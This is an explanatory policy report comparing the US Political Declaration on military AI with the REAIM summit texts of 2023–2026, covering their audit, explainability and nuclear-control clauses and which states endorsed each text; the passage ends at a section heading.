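# The US Political Declaration on Military AI and the REAIM Summits

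## What are the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits?

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a two-page statement on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The US government drafted it, publishing a first version in February 2023 (the February text) and a revised one that November (the November text). Other governments can endorse it to declare political support without taking on a legal duty. The US unveiled the February text in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of conferences that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit so far has ended with its own document: the Call to Action in The Hague in 2023, the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024 and the Pathways to Action in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026.

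### What counts as military AI

Military AI covers far more than weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the phrase "military AI capabilities" in the November text means more than autonomous weapons. (Of the two, only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped to develop the text; Chris Jenks is a legal adviser in the US Army.) They say it includes weapons, software that merges intelligence and surveillance data, and systems for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. It also includes decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a decision that a person then makes, such as the choice of a target. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey for the American Society of International Law, also includes logistics, communications,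 planning and training.

The same measures therefore apply to the guidance software in a missile and to a program that ranks sergeants for promotion. This breadth helps explain why the word "appropriate" appears so often in the November text. Steene and Jenks read it as a sliding scale, with more rigorous testing and stronger safeguards where a failure would have worse consequences. The Blueprint for Action, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), instead names some uses that may deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat, and AI in cyber, electronic and information operations.

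In the November text, the endorsing states describe AI as machines' ability to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. Their examples are recognising patterns, learning from experience, drawing conclusions, making predictions and generating recommendations. The February text listed "taking action" instead of generating recommendations. The states describe autonomy as a spectrum that involves a system operating without further human intervention after someone activates it. AI and autonomy don't always occur together. A program that recommends targets to an officer is AI with little or no autonomy, while an old-fashioned sea mine arguably has some autonomy and no AI. The states also acknowledge that both concepts are open to a range of interpretations, so the definitions don't settle hard cases.

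### Four terms for checking a system

Much of what follows depends on understanding four terms, which one imaginary system can illustrate. Suppose an army uses a program that scans drone footage and labels each vehicle as military or civilian.

The program is *auditable* if its makers built and documented it so that an authorised examiner can check what data and procedure they used to make it. An examiner might learn from the records that all the training images came from deserts, although the army now operates in forests.

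*Traceability* is the ability to follow a system's output or behaviour back to the data, design and decisions behind it. If the program labels a school bus as a troop carrier, an investigator with good records can find out which version was running, which data went into it and which officer approved it for use.

*Explainability* is the degree to which a person can be told why a system produced a particular output. An operator might learn, for instance, that the system mislabelled the bus mainly because of its colour and roof rack. An army can have complete documentation of how a large neural network was trained and still be unable to explain a particular output.

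*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. An analyst who has seen the program get two hundred labels right may approve the next one at a glance. The risk matters most for decision-support systems, because the human check is their main safeguard.

### A political text and a treaty

The Political Declaration and the three REAIM documents are political texts that are not legally binding. A state joins a treaty by consenting to be bound, usually through signature and then ratification, and it breaks international law if it later violates the terms. A government endorses a political text by announcing its support. If it then does nothing, other governments can complain or embarrass it, but they have no breach of law to point to. According to Steene and Jenks, the Declaration neither changes the existing legal obligations of endorsing states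 nor adds new ones.

International humanitarian law still governs conduct in armed conflict, including the protection of civilians, and its fundamental principles bind every state as customary law, whatever that state has endorsed. The November text's call for lawful use of AI in war therefore repeats a duty that states already had. But measures such as the one on auditing have only political force, unless a state's own laws or other commitments require the same thing.

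The wording of the November text reflects its status. It uses "should" for the ten measures and reserves "will" for six follow-up pledges by the endorsing states: to implement the measures, to make their commitment public and release appropriate information about implementation, to support other efforts at responsible and lawful use, to keep talking to one another, to refine the measures or add new ones, and to promote them to the rest of the world.

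### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Before 2023, most diplomacy on military AI took place in Geneva and dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons systems, which are, roughly, weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts. The group's work led to eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019, then slowed. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* found that, as of October 2023, states had not even agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems, though a clear majority already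 wanted a binding instrument.

The obstacle is procedural as well as political, because the parties decide by consensus and one state can stop any decision. The most recent example is the convention's review conference in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and the expert group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in the newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International, describes the last night of drafting. At around two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become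 "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

Løvold's group, which wants a treaty, was unhappy with the result, but news reports agree on the outcome. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that states will "elaborate" an instrument and the experts will report in 2028, with no mention of a legally binding text. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal a "significant achievement" but granted that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

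Governments frustrated with the Geneva talks had been pursuing different alternatives well before that night. Some supporters of a ban wanted to move the question to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The United States opposed a binding agreement and wanted guidance on how existing law applies. The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM to widen the conversation beyond autonomous weapons, according to RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies. A voluntary political text gets around the consensus rule because a government that dislikes it can stay out but cannot stop others from endorsing it. But the states with the most reason to object are also the most likely to stay out.

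### The US declaration

The Political Declaration grew out of rules the Pentagon had written for itself. In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. NATO adopted a similar set in 2021. The February 2023 text turned these principles into twelve practices for any state to adopt. Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented it on 16 February as the possible start of a process in which other governments could comment. By that October, the United States had still announced no endorsing states.

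That changed on 1 November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed a revised version. Later that month Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put the number at 47. The revision cut the twelve practices to ten measures. The February text, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), opened by requiring that AI in armed conflict accord with humanitarian law. The November text more broadly requires all military use of AI to comply with applicable international law. Other changes loosened the text. The February call for measures to be "applied across the life cycle" of a system became a call to implement them "at relevant stages" of it. The November measures also omit the February guideline on keeping appropriate levels of human judgement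 over AI systems, although one comes close by calling for training that lets personnel make "context-informed judgments".

In brief, the ten measures of the November text call on states to:

- A: have their armed forces adopt and implement the principles;
- B: take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep the use of AI lawful, and consider how AI could better protect civilians;
- C: put senior officials in charge of overseeing the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons;
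- D: take active steps to minimise unintended bias;
- E: ensure that the relevant personnel exercise appropriate care;
- F: make the development of systems auditable by their own defence personnel;
- G: train the people who use systems or approve their use, partly to reduce automation bias;
- H: give each system explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it for them;
- I: test safety, security and effectiveness over a system's whole life, and check that systems which keep learning do not lose critical safety features;
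- J: build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Some of the qualifiers that look like hedging have a purpose. Steene and Jenks defend "unintended" in measure D by pointing out that an army short of linguists may deliberately bias its promotion software towards candidates with language skills. They defend "minimise" by arguing that nobody can eliminate unintended bias completely. Measure C, however, is limited to a system's development and deployment. Its use in operations falls under measures B, E and G.

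The endorsing states first met as a group on 19 and 20 March 2024, when the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries. They planned three working groups and chose five states to lead them (the United States, Canada, Portugal, Austria and Bahrain), according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

### The REAIM summits

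REAIM is looser in membership than the US track. Companies, universities and campaign groups attend alongside governments, and its documents address all of them.

The first summit took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Government of the Netherlands counted some 2,000 delegates. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, the programme included about 25 public panels and a closed meeting of 80 states, to which the hosts had not invited Russia. The Call to Action, which 57 states supported, called for continued dialogue and the sharing of knowledge and good practice, but contained few concrete measures. The Dutch government also announced a Global Commission to study the subject. The commission's report, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), came out in September 2025 and maps military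 uses of AI well beyond autonomous weapons.

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom co-hosted, and 96 countries sent representatives, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. Both the United States and China attended. The summit's Blueprint for Action, which 61 states supported, has twenty paragraphs and is more practical than the Call to Action. It covers the effects of AI on peace and security, responsible use, and future governance, and includes a call to keep humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons.

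Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Particle News, a news aggregator, reported that 85 countries attended, but this figure should be treated with some caution. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) recommends ways to put the earlier principles into practice, with separate recommendations for national governments, cooperation between states, and work with industry. It suggests that each country name a responsible official, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer. The *A Coruña Declaration* from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 endorsing states.

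### How the two tracks relate

The US track and REAIM started in the same building in the same week, but the Call to Action and the February text do not mention each other. Just Security found the relationship between them unclear at the time. States made the link explicit in Seoul. In paragraph 19 of the Blueprint for Action, they acknowledge the Political Declaration, list it beside the Geneva expert group and other initiatives, and ask that all of them complement one another. The Pathways to Action of February 2026 builds on the two earlier REAIM documents and refers to the Geneva group, but does not mention the Political Declaration.

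It refers instead to two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI in the military domain. Under the second, states scheduled an informal exchange in Geneva for June 2026. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, has advised all three host governments. Its director, Robin Geiss, told the A Coruña summit that REAIM had reached an inflection point.

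## What do the texts ask for on audits, transparency and explanation?

The Political Declaration and the REAIM documents treat these subjects differently, though much of the difference is in a few words. The Declaration calls on states to make the development of their military AI auditable by their own defence staff, but none of its measures covers explaining a system's outputs. The first REAIM document has no audit clause, the second covers explanation, and the third adds audit trails.

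### How the audit clause developed

The clause goes back to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. In October 2019 the board proposed that the Pentagon's AI should be "traceable", a term it chose to match principles the United States had approved at the OECD that May. The board's supporting paper, *AI Principles*, says that "technical experts" should have an appropriate understanding of the systems, including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

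For development, the board recommended datasheets, which are documents that describe what a dataset contains, when and how it was collected, how it was labelled, and what uses it suits. For systems already in service, it suggested logs of who used a system and for what purpose, reviews after each deployment, and regular testing with hypothetical cases to check for bias or brittleness. It noted that small devices at the front may not have room to store the data for these reviews.

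The board dealt with explainability separately, under its principle that AI should be "reliable". It thought the level of explanation should depend on the mission. A system may need less assurance, or none, if nobody's life, well-being or property is at risk, but it needs more when lives are at stake.

When the Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020, it changed "technical experts" to "relevant personnel" (U.S. Department of Defense, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). The new term could include commanders and lawyers as well as engineers, although the department still decides who is relevant. The principle containing this term applied to both the development and deployment of the department's AI. None of the five principles mentioned explainability.

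The U.S. Department of Defense's revised directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to make a weapon's technology and data appropriately "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, identifies this line as new in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He connects it with the rise of deep learning, because deep neural networks are often hard to see into or explain.

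Three weeks later the State Department published the February text, which omits the words "explainable" and "transparent". The Inside Unmanned Systems article *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces all twelve practices. The relevant one calls for "auditable methodologies, data sources, design procedures, and documentation" without naming an auditor.

In measure F of the November text, the endorsing states restored the call for transparency and specified who should be able to audit a system. Its methods, data and documents should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The states still left out explainability. Steene and Jenks don't discuss the omission, but one plausible reason is that the Declaration has a broader scope than the Pentagon directive, which covers only weapon systems, while the Declaration also covers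 payroll software.

### Who can audit, and what they can audit

Steene and Jenks write that measure F isn't meant to suggest or require that anyone outside a state's defence establishment should be able to understand and audit the material. It therefore gives no access to a court, a parliamentary committee, an allied army or a UN inspector. Supporters of outside auditing could have argued that the February wording allowed for it, but they can't easily argue that about the November wording.

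There is a clear security reason to limit who sees these records, since someone who knows what images a targeting program learned from can fool it more easily. But internal auditors work for the same establishment that wants the system in service, and the Declaration contains no safeguard for their independence. Measure F doesn't forbid wider access, so a government could open the same records to a cleared committee of legislators and still comply.

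The wording of measure F limits it in two other ways. "Auditable" means that an audit must be possible, so a state can satisfy the measure without ever carrying one out. The measure covers only how states develop AI capabilities, whereas the 2020 principle also included deployment and "operational methods". An army could therefore comply while keeping excellent records of how a contractor trained a program but no record of what the program recommended in use.

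Measure F does have some practical effect on contractors. If a company built the software and treats its training data as a trade secret, defence staff can't audit that data. A government that takes the measure seriously would have to secure access to it in the contract.

### Training and public information

Measure F is about the people who examine a system, and measure G is about those who use it or approve its use. Users and approvers need enough training to understand what the system can and can't do, to make "context-informed judgments", and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The February text already had the first two aims, and the November text added the third.

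Steene and Jenks expect that a sufficient understanding of a system will reduce automation bias. That seems right, but training teaches an operator about a system in general. It doesn't explain why the system made a particular recommendation or give the operator time to question it.

The November text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* ends with six pledges. In the one relevant to people outside the armed forces, the endorsing states promise to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". This appears to be a gain in transparency, because the February pledges, as Inside Unmanned Systems summarised them, included a public commitment but no release of information.

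The pledge is a gain, but it is loosely worded. The states set no deadline, format or minimum content, and each state decides what is appropriate to publish. A defence ministry could publish a four-page policy on responsible AI that mentions no particular system and reasonably say it had kept the pledge.

### What else changed between February and November

The entry for the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, dates the final text to 9 November 2023. Several changes besides the one to the audit clause affect how much outsiders can learn and how much a state has to do.

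The February version of the Declaration said states should "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for their armed forces. The November version dropped the call to publish and said states should adopt and implement "these principles", meaning the ones in the Declaration. The Declaration is itself public, which limits the loss, but a state that writes more detailed rules of its own is no longer specifically asked to publish them.

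The loss of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is more surprising, because Scharre calls that phrase a centrepiece of the US position in UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had kept it in its directive that January, so American weapons designers worked under a rule on human judgement that the declaration no longer contained. The domestic rules now look less settled too. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon's new AI strategy leaves out the department's AI ethics principles, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum has ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days.

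The drafters also removed the February text's call for states to discuss how to apply the practices when they sell military AI abroad. This matters for auditing because many armies will buy such systems instead of building them. Under measure F, the buyer's defence staff should be able to audit the system, but nothing in the November text specifically encourages the seller to hand over the records. The drafters removed a clause on nuclear weapons as well. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, urged the United States to pursue that clause again.

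Some smaller edits turned requirements into examples. Under the February version, states were to engineer their systems so that someone could disengage or deactivate them. Under the November version, they were to adopt "appropriate safeguards", with deactivation as one example. Monitoring of systems that keep learning also became an example rather than a requirement. Another edit changed "effective steps" on legal compliance to "appropriate steps".

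Overall, the November text gives governments more room to decide what compliance means, although some of the revisions ask more of them. It adds references to automation bias and the release of information, and a call to consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians. It also asks senior officials to oversee high-consequence systems "effectively and appropriately", where the February text only asked them to oversee.

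### The three REAIM documents

The Call to Action contains much less on these points than the February text. In paragraph 12, REAIM participants stress safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This caveat is useful because an officer who has to approve forty recommendations in an hour can't provide much oversight. In paragraph 13, they recognise that military users should sufficiently understand a system's characteristics, the consequences of using it, and limitations such as biased data. They also call for research and training on how far users rely on AI.

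Paragraph 10 of the Call to Action, on data, comes closest to addressing audits. In it, supporters affirm that organisations should set up adequate controls on data quality from the early design phase, including for training data. Such controls would produce some of the records an auditor needs, but the document has no audit clause and doesn't mention explainability or traceability.

Both terms first appeared in the Blueprint for Action in 2024. In paragraph 9(f), REAIM (2024) participants acknowledge that relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs" of military AI. An auditor working under measure F examines how people made the system, while paragraph 9(f) concerns its outputs, perhaps years later and during an operation.

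It is also harder to achieve. The second sentence of 9(f) adds that efforts to improve explainability and traceability "need to continue", which implies that armies can't fully do this yet. The word "trust" is also awkward, because people can trust a system too much and the Blueprint doesn't mention automation bias. A sensible reading is that personnel should trust an output only when they have good grounds to, but the Blueprint doesn't state this.

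The Blueprint has no audit clause either. Paragraph 10 commits states only to further discussions on developing rigorous testing, national oversight, continuous monitoring and clear accountability frameworks.

The Pathways to Action goes furthest on record-keeping. In paragraph 18, REAIM participants invite states and others to "maintain audit trails and documentation across the life cycle", including ways to report incidents and learn from them. An audit trail is a running record of what a system did and who did what with it. The phrase "across the life cycle" covers the period of use, which measure F does not. Under paragraph 20, states need only "consider" measures that could help to establish responsibility after something goes wrong, such as digital forensics (recovering evidence from computer systems), after-action reviews and investigations.

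The Pathways is more cautious about explanation than the Blueprint. Paragraph 11 lists traceability and explainability among the challenges that better assurance methods can address, and warns that AI may advance faster than those methods. Paragraph 14 covers risk assessments before deployment and recognises a need to consider the risks around explainability. Paragraph 25 supports research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. None of these paragraphs repeats the Blueprint's expectation that personnel should be able to explain outputs, although the Pathways builds on the Blueprint as a whole.

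Paragraph 23 suggests voluntary confidence-building measures for transparency between states. Governments could share their policies, oversight arrangements and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, where consistent with national security. They might also explore visits to one another's facilities. Such exchanges could show a rival that an army has a serious review process, but they wouldn't let the rival check any particular weapon.

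| Text | How a system was made | Understanding its outputs | Information for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| February text, 2023 | Auditable, with no auditor named | Training for users | States publish their principles |
| Call to Action, 2023 | Controls on data quality | Users understand characteristics and limits | Exchange of good practice |
| November text, 2023 | Auditable by a state's own defence staff | Training for users, partly against automation bias | "Appropriate information" on implementation |
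| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Further talks on testing and oversight | Personnel can explain and trace outputs | Exchange of information and case studies |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Audit trails across the life cycle | Risk assessments and interpretability research | Voluntary sharing of policies and methods |

### A worked example

To see where these clauses apply, suppose an army has a tool that examines drone images, each showing one vehicle, and flags the vehicles it classifies as military. In testing, the tool was right on 790 of 800 images of open ground and 160 of 200 images of towns. The manual therefore gives its accuracy as 95% (950 of 1,000), although its accuracy in towns was 80%.

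An auditor with access to the test records could find this in an afternoon. Four-fifths of the test images showed open ground, so the headline figure mostly reflects accuracy there. If half of the army's real images came from towns, overall accuracy would fall to about 89%, even if the tool did as well on each type of terrain as it did in the tests. The auditor would also see that the town figure is based on only 200 images, so by the usual statistical estimate the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 86%.

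Measure F covers the auditor's access to those records. Under Measures H and I, the army should then decide whether the tool's defined use includes towns and, if it does, test the tool properly there. Paragraph 15 of the Pathways similarly ties each system to the uses for which it has been tested and validated.

Even if a commander knows from the audit that the tool is right 80% of the time, a vehicle it flags can be much less than 80% likely to be military. Suppose 50 of a town's 1,000 vehicles are military, and the tool is right 80% of the time on both military and civilian vehicles. It will flag 40 of the 50 military vehicles and 190 of the 950 civilian ones, so only 40 of its 230 flags, or about 17%, will be correct.

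That number can't be worked out from the development records alone, because it depends on how many military vehicles are in this particular town. This gap falls under measure G, since a well-trained commander would know to ask about it but one with automation bias would not. Paragraph 13 of the Call to Action addresses the same issue in more general terms.

A commander who gets the arithmetic right still doesn't know why the tool flagged a particular pickup truck. It may have reacted to a mounted gun or to a ladder on the roof. No measure in the Declaration addresses this problem, but paragraph 9(f) of the Blueprint does. If the tool is a large neural network, however, its makers may be unable to explain the flag reliably. The Pathways recommend that the army consider the risk of unexplained outputs before deployment, and that states support research on the problem.

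If the army then destroys the truck and it turns out to have been carrying ladders, investigators will want the original image, the software version, the name of the officer who approved the strike and how long that officer took to decide. These are records of use, so they fall under paragraphs 18 and 20 of the Pathways, not measure F. The driver's family might want the same records, but none of the clauses entitles them to see any.

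## Which states endorsed each text, which did not, and why?

The United States endorsed all of these texts except the 2026 Pathways to Action. China has endorsed only the Call to Action. Russia, Israel and India have endorsed none of the three REAIM documents, and had not endorsed the Political Declaration as of November 2023.

| | Political Declaration | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
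|---|---|---|---|---|
| States attending | Not a summit text | About 80 | 96 | 85 |
| Endorsements at launch or close | US alone in February 2023; 32 on 1 November | 57 | 61 | 35 |
| Latest count | 58 (December 2024) | 57 | 63 | 45 (July 2026) |
| United States | Drafted and endorsed it | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Not an endorser in November 2023 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |
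| Russia | Not an endorser in November 2023 | No invitation | No invitation | Did not endorse |
| Israel | Not an endorser in November 2023 | Did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| India | Not an endorser in November 2023 | Did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |

States are missing from the lists of endorsers for different reasons. China sent a delegation to Seoul and took part in the ministers' discussion but chose not to support the outcome, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Russia couldn't take part in The Hague or Seoul because the hosts didn't invite it. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attribute the decision not to invite Russia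 in 2024 to its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Other governments join after the closing day, so a list from that day understates support.

### How the endorsements added up

Steene and Jenks count 32 states that had endorsed the Political Declaration as of 1 November 2023. Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* gives 31 for that date and 45 for mid-November, but it counts only foreign governments, so adding the United States makes 32 and 46. Vergun's figure of 47 later that month suggests one more state had joined. Akin Gump gives 54 for the March 2024 meeting, and Palayer and Bruun, citing the State Department, give 58 for the end of that year. By then growth had slowed to four new states in nine months.

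These totals are a poor measure of military weight. The U.S. State Department's November list (2023) includes Japan, South Korea, Germany, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, but also San Marino and Iceland, which has no army.

The number of states that endorsed the Call to Action is usually given as 57 or "about 60", and 57 is the more exact figure. Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) used the round number on the day. Courthouse News reported that twenty attending states had not signed by the end, which would also leave 60 if 80 attended. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it.

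China endorsed the Call to Action at the first summit, in The Hague, but some reports from 2026 get this wrong. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, Reuters, 2026) treats the first two summits together and describes around 60 endorsing nations "excluding China", which is true only of Seoul. *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* (Lee), Reuters' report from Seoul, includes China among the states that had endorsed the Call to Action the year before. Courthouse News also named China as a signatory when the first summit closed.

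South Korea, the summit's host, counted 61 states endorsing the Blueprint in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Palayer and Bruun give 63, and the most likely explanation is that two governments joined after the summit. Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, but its rival India did not.

Support for the Pathways started much lower. On the closing day, 35 of the 85 attending states (about 41%) endorsed it, compared with 64% in Seoul and roughly 71% in The Hague. Three weeks later the total was 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45. Even if all ten late joiners had attended, only 53% of attending states would have endorsed it.

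Some close US allies are missing from Spain's list, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All five had co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI in December 2025, according to the SIPRI chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). So they had few objections to discussing the subject, and something else probably kept them off the list.

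### The reasons for staying out

Governments have rarely explained why they did not endorse a text. When twenty of them left The Hague without signing, Courthouse News noted that their reasons weren't immediately clear. Much of the evidence below therefore comes from analysts or from votes and statements in other forums, and it is weaker than a government's own account of its choice.

Lee counted China among roughly 30 states that sent representatives to Seoul but didn't back the Blueprint, and quotes no Chinese official on why. The Blueprint's greater detail may have been a reason. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that the first summit had been about shared understanding and the second was moving towards action. China doesn't seem to reject all international discussion of military AI. In December 2025 it neither voted against the general UN resolution on military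 AI nor abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Beijing may prefer the UN to a summit series that US allies run, but that is an inference from its votes.

**Russia** has been more explicit, but about the UN's work rather than REAIM's. It voted against the first General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024, which the Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored. According to Palayer and Bruun, Russia argued that the resolution could fragment existing talks such as those in Geneva, pre-empt future rules, rely on unclear terms and reflect the views of a non-inclusive group of states. The last objection probably applies to REAIM too, since the same two governments started the summits and had not invited Russia.

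In their accounts of the summits, SIPRI and Reuters don't report why Israel and India declined the REAIM texts. The two governments' statements in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons give some indication of their concerns. Bruun and colleagues report that both had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and that states with such reservations questioned whether control would then be necessary at every stage of design, deployment and use. Israel also opposed blanket limits on where armies could use autonomous weapons and against what, arguing that lawfulness depends on context. However, these positions concern a possible treaty and can't fully explain why a state would decline a voluntary text.

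The United States changed its position between 2024 and 2026, as Donald Trump's administration replaced Joe Biden's. It voted for the UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against its successor in 2025. The US delegation said the second text risked creating a global regime to "institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Klare connects this objection with Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

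This official explanation concerns the UN resolution, not the Pathways, which the United States declined to endorse two months later. The objection also fits the Pathways poorly, because that document creates no regime and its recommendations are voluntary. The administration seems more likely to have become wary of any multilateral text on AI than to have objected to a particular paragraph. There is no evidence, for example, that it objected to the paragraph on audit trails.

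**Other states in A Coruña.** Several attendees and delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. She doesn't name the delegates or the countries. RSIS adds that in the weeks before the summit, governments worried that the United States might annex Greenland and disagreed over Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies.

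The five eastern members of NATO missing from Spain's list would fit this account, since they rely heavily on American protection. But Finland, Romania and Ukraine are at least as exposed to Russia, and all three endorsed. The five had also co-sponsored the UN resolution that the United States opposed. If they feared annoying Washington in February, either the Greenland dispute had made that riskier or signing a summit text seemed more conspicuous to them than co-sponsoring a resolution. Some of them may have had more ordinary reasons, such as slow approval at home.

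Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR gave Waldersee a different explanation, saying that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government wants responsible limits but fears that its adversaries won't observe them. Both explanations are plausible and come from people who were close to the talks, but neither includes an example of a state that declined for that reason.

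Timing may also have contributed. RSIS argues that the summit lost momentum when the organisers postponed it from the second half of 2025. It rejects the suggestion that the new UN talks drew states away, pointing out that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored those too. That shows the sponsors meant the two processes to support each other, but not that other governments saw a need to endorse both.

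### The clause on nuclear weapons

A clause on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons has appeared in some of these texts and been left out of others. Its wording goes back to a paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote in 2022 for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) quotes their commitment to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical" to such decisions. This wording covers both the final order to launch and the steps that inform a leader's decision, such as assessing a warning of an incoming attack.

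The United States included this commitment in the February text of the Political Declaration but removed it from the November text. Palayer and Bruun, citing Depp's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), explain that some states were reluctant to support the Declaration because they saw the provision as legitimising nuclear weapons. A state that thinks nobody should have nuclear weapons may not want to endorse a rule for using them properly.

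This is the best evidence that the clause affected any state's choice, though neither work names the states concerned. The November list is consistent with it, since Ireland, Malta and San Marino, all parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, endorsed once the clause was gone. But the drafters changed many other things at the same time, and American diplomats had spent months recruiting supporters, so the rise in endorsements can't be credited to this one deletion.

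The clause appeared again in the Seoul Blueprint, which calls it essential to keep human control and involvement in actions "concerning nuclear weapons employment", as quoted in AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The participants added that this was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which partly answers the earlier objection about legitimacy. They also included a separate point on keeping AI from helping terrorists and others acquire weapons of mass destruction.

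China attended the Seoul summit but didn't sign, and some commentators connected its decision with the clause. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* mentioned China's decision not to sign alongside an earlier White House disclosure that Beijing had refused a commitment in this area. This is some evidence of a link, but there is good reason to doubt that the clause was decisive. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* recounts that in November 2024, two months after Seoul, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that decisions on using nuclear weapons should remain under human control. China therefore accepted at least the core of the principle in a bilateral agreement. The Blueprint's wording was broader, which may have mattered to Beijing.

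The outcome in A Coruña also counts against the theory. The Pathways text from REAIM contains no nuclear clause, but China didn't endorse it. The United States didn't endorse it either, and it had written the clause into its own draft three years earlier. Most of the other states that declined in Seoul have no nuclear weapons, so the clause would not have required anything of them.

REAIM's Global Commission had gone further and recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over the authorisation of nuclear use. RSIS finds it unsurprising that the Pathways omits the subject, because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That would explain resistance to a binding agreement, but not why the Pathways dropped a non-binding sentence that France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States had all endorsed in Seoul. Nobody involved in the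 drafting appears to have given a public reason for leaving it out.

### The vote on UN resolution 80/23

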